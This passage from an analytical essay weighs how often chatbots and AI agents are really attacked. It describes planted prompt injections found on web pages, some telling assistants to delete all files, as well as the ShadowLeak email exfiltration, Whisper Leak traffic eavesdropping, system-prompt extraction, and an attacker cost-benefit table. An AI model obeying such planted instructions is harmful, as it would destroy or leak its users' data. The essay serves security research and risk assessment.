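Google carried out a similar search of the public web. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes its finding that most people who planted these prompts seemed to be running experiments or pranks and had not copied the more advanced attacks. A few sites told the visitor's AI assistant to delete all the files on the computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found live examples by searching for familiar phrases.

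These searches fit the view that real attackers use simple methods, but they would have missed the most dangerous cases. The email in ShadowLeak looked like office business and sat in a private mailbox, which a web search can't reach. A search for well-known phrases would also miss any attacker who avoids them.

### Faster and cheaper, with familiar methods

Most threat reports from 2025 and 2026 describe criminals and states using AI to attack ordinary computer systems. These reports contain little about how often anyone attacks a chatbot, but they show what skills and methods attackers have.

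In late 2025, ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reported in its *November cyber roundup* that Google had judged existing AI hacking tools not very successful. Anthropic said its model had made up usernames and passwords during an attack and had presented public information as secret. Attackers who rely on a model therefore have to check whether the information it gives them is real, as do researchers who ask a model for its system prompt.

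A year later, AI-assisted attacks were common enough for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to publish advice on them in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the increase in several sectors since September. Attackers combined programs written for red teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel". The most prominent of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

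According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers exploited default or leaked passwords, weak APIs and badly configured systems. A security firm counted 8,105 machines running such tools, though some of them may belong to legitimate testers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that attackers a company would once have dismissed as unskilled may now be a serious threat.

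This evidence supports both sides of the argument about realism. Apruzzese and colleagues were right that attackers prefer simple methods, and the NCSC's annual figures support this. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a flaw in a remote service. But some attacks need thousands of dull attempts, which would once have put off most criminals, and an agent can now make those attempts overnight.

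Attackers' methods may not stay simple. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that AI had helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. The NCSC still expected states and criminals to use AI mainly to expand existing methods, but in December it followed its November advice with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

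### Why few reports prove little

Published cases of criminals stealing data from chatbots are rare, and it is tempting to conclude that the thefts are too. But a theft becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to the chatbot and publishes the finding. If q is the chance that all three happen, the chance that n thefts produce no public report is

P(no report) = (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that half of victims notice the theft, a fifth of those trace it to the chatbot, and a fifth of those publish what they found. Then q, the chance that a given theft becomes public, is 2%, and there is a 55% chance that none of 30 thefts would become public.

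For some attacks, q is much lower. ShadowLeak left almost nothing for the victim or the employer to notice. Probes of a shared cache look like ordinary prompts in the provider's logs. An eavesdropper using Whisper Leak sends nothing to the victim or the chatbot, so there is no log entry to find. Companies also have reason to keep quiet about thefts they discover, unless the law requires disclosure.

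A lack of reports is stronger evidence that an attack is rare when its effects are obvious. A criminal who runs up a large bill on a stolen API key will usually be noticed, and a gang that demands a ransom has to contact its victim. If such crimes often began with a leaked system prompt, some investigators would probably have said so. Apruzzese and colleagues were suitably careful. They answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, near the end of their slides for a 2023 conference.

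### What each attacker stands to gain

Without good counts, costs and payoffs are the best guide to who would carry out an attack. A rational attacker with a goal worth V picks the method with the highest

p V − C

where p is the chance of success and C includes money, working time and the risk of punishment. The attacker compares an attack on a chatbot with every other way to get the same thing, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example of the knocked-over stop sign.

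| Attacker | What they want from a chatbot | Likeliest method | Main cost | An easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | Hidden instructions, or a forbidden answer | Asking in the chat window | An evening | Reading a published copy |
| Criminal | Passwords, private mail, money | A planted email or a malicious prompt to paste | Finding a way to get the data out | Phishing, or passwords that have already leaked |
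| Competitor | A product's instructions, or a model's abilities | Extracting the prompt, or collecting answers in bulk | From almost nothing to millions of queries | Using an open model |
| State | Who is discussing a subject, or one person's chats | Watching encrypted traffic | Access to the network, which it often has | Ordering the company to hand over records |

Curious users have the least to gain, but an attempt takes almost no effort, which explains why system prompts leak within days of a product's launch. At the appliance shop, a customer who learned the €40 limit could make false claims just below it. The shop would lose more if many customers read about the limit on a forum than if one customer were a highly skilled attacker.

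Criminals need a method that works on many people. Email costs almost nothing to send, so even a low success rate could be profitable. If 100,000 people let an assistant read their mail and 0.2% of the assistants obeyed a planted instruction, the sender would reach 200 mailboxes. That rate is only illustrative, because it comes from harmless instructions on web pages, and the criminal would still need a way to extract the data that the provider hadn't blocked. By contrast, few criminals would spend $200 on the random personal details that the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT produced.

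Competitors can afford to send many queries, and the accusations of distillation against Chinese companies involve millions. Competitors have little use for another customer's prompts, and they risk large losses in court unless the provider can't effectively sue them.

Some attacks are worthwhile only for states, because a state may value information about a single dissident more than a criminal values a thousand mailboxes. States can also act on suspicions far too weak for a court. A government can demand records from a chatbot company within its reach, so Whisper Leak would be more useful against people who use a foreign chatbot whose owner would refuse.
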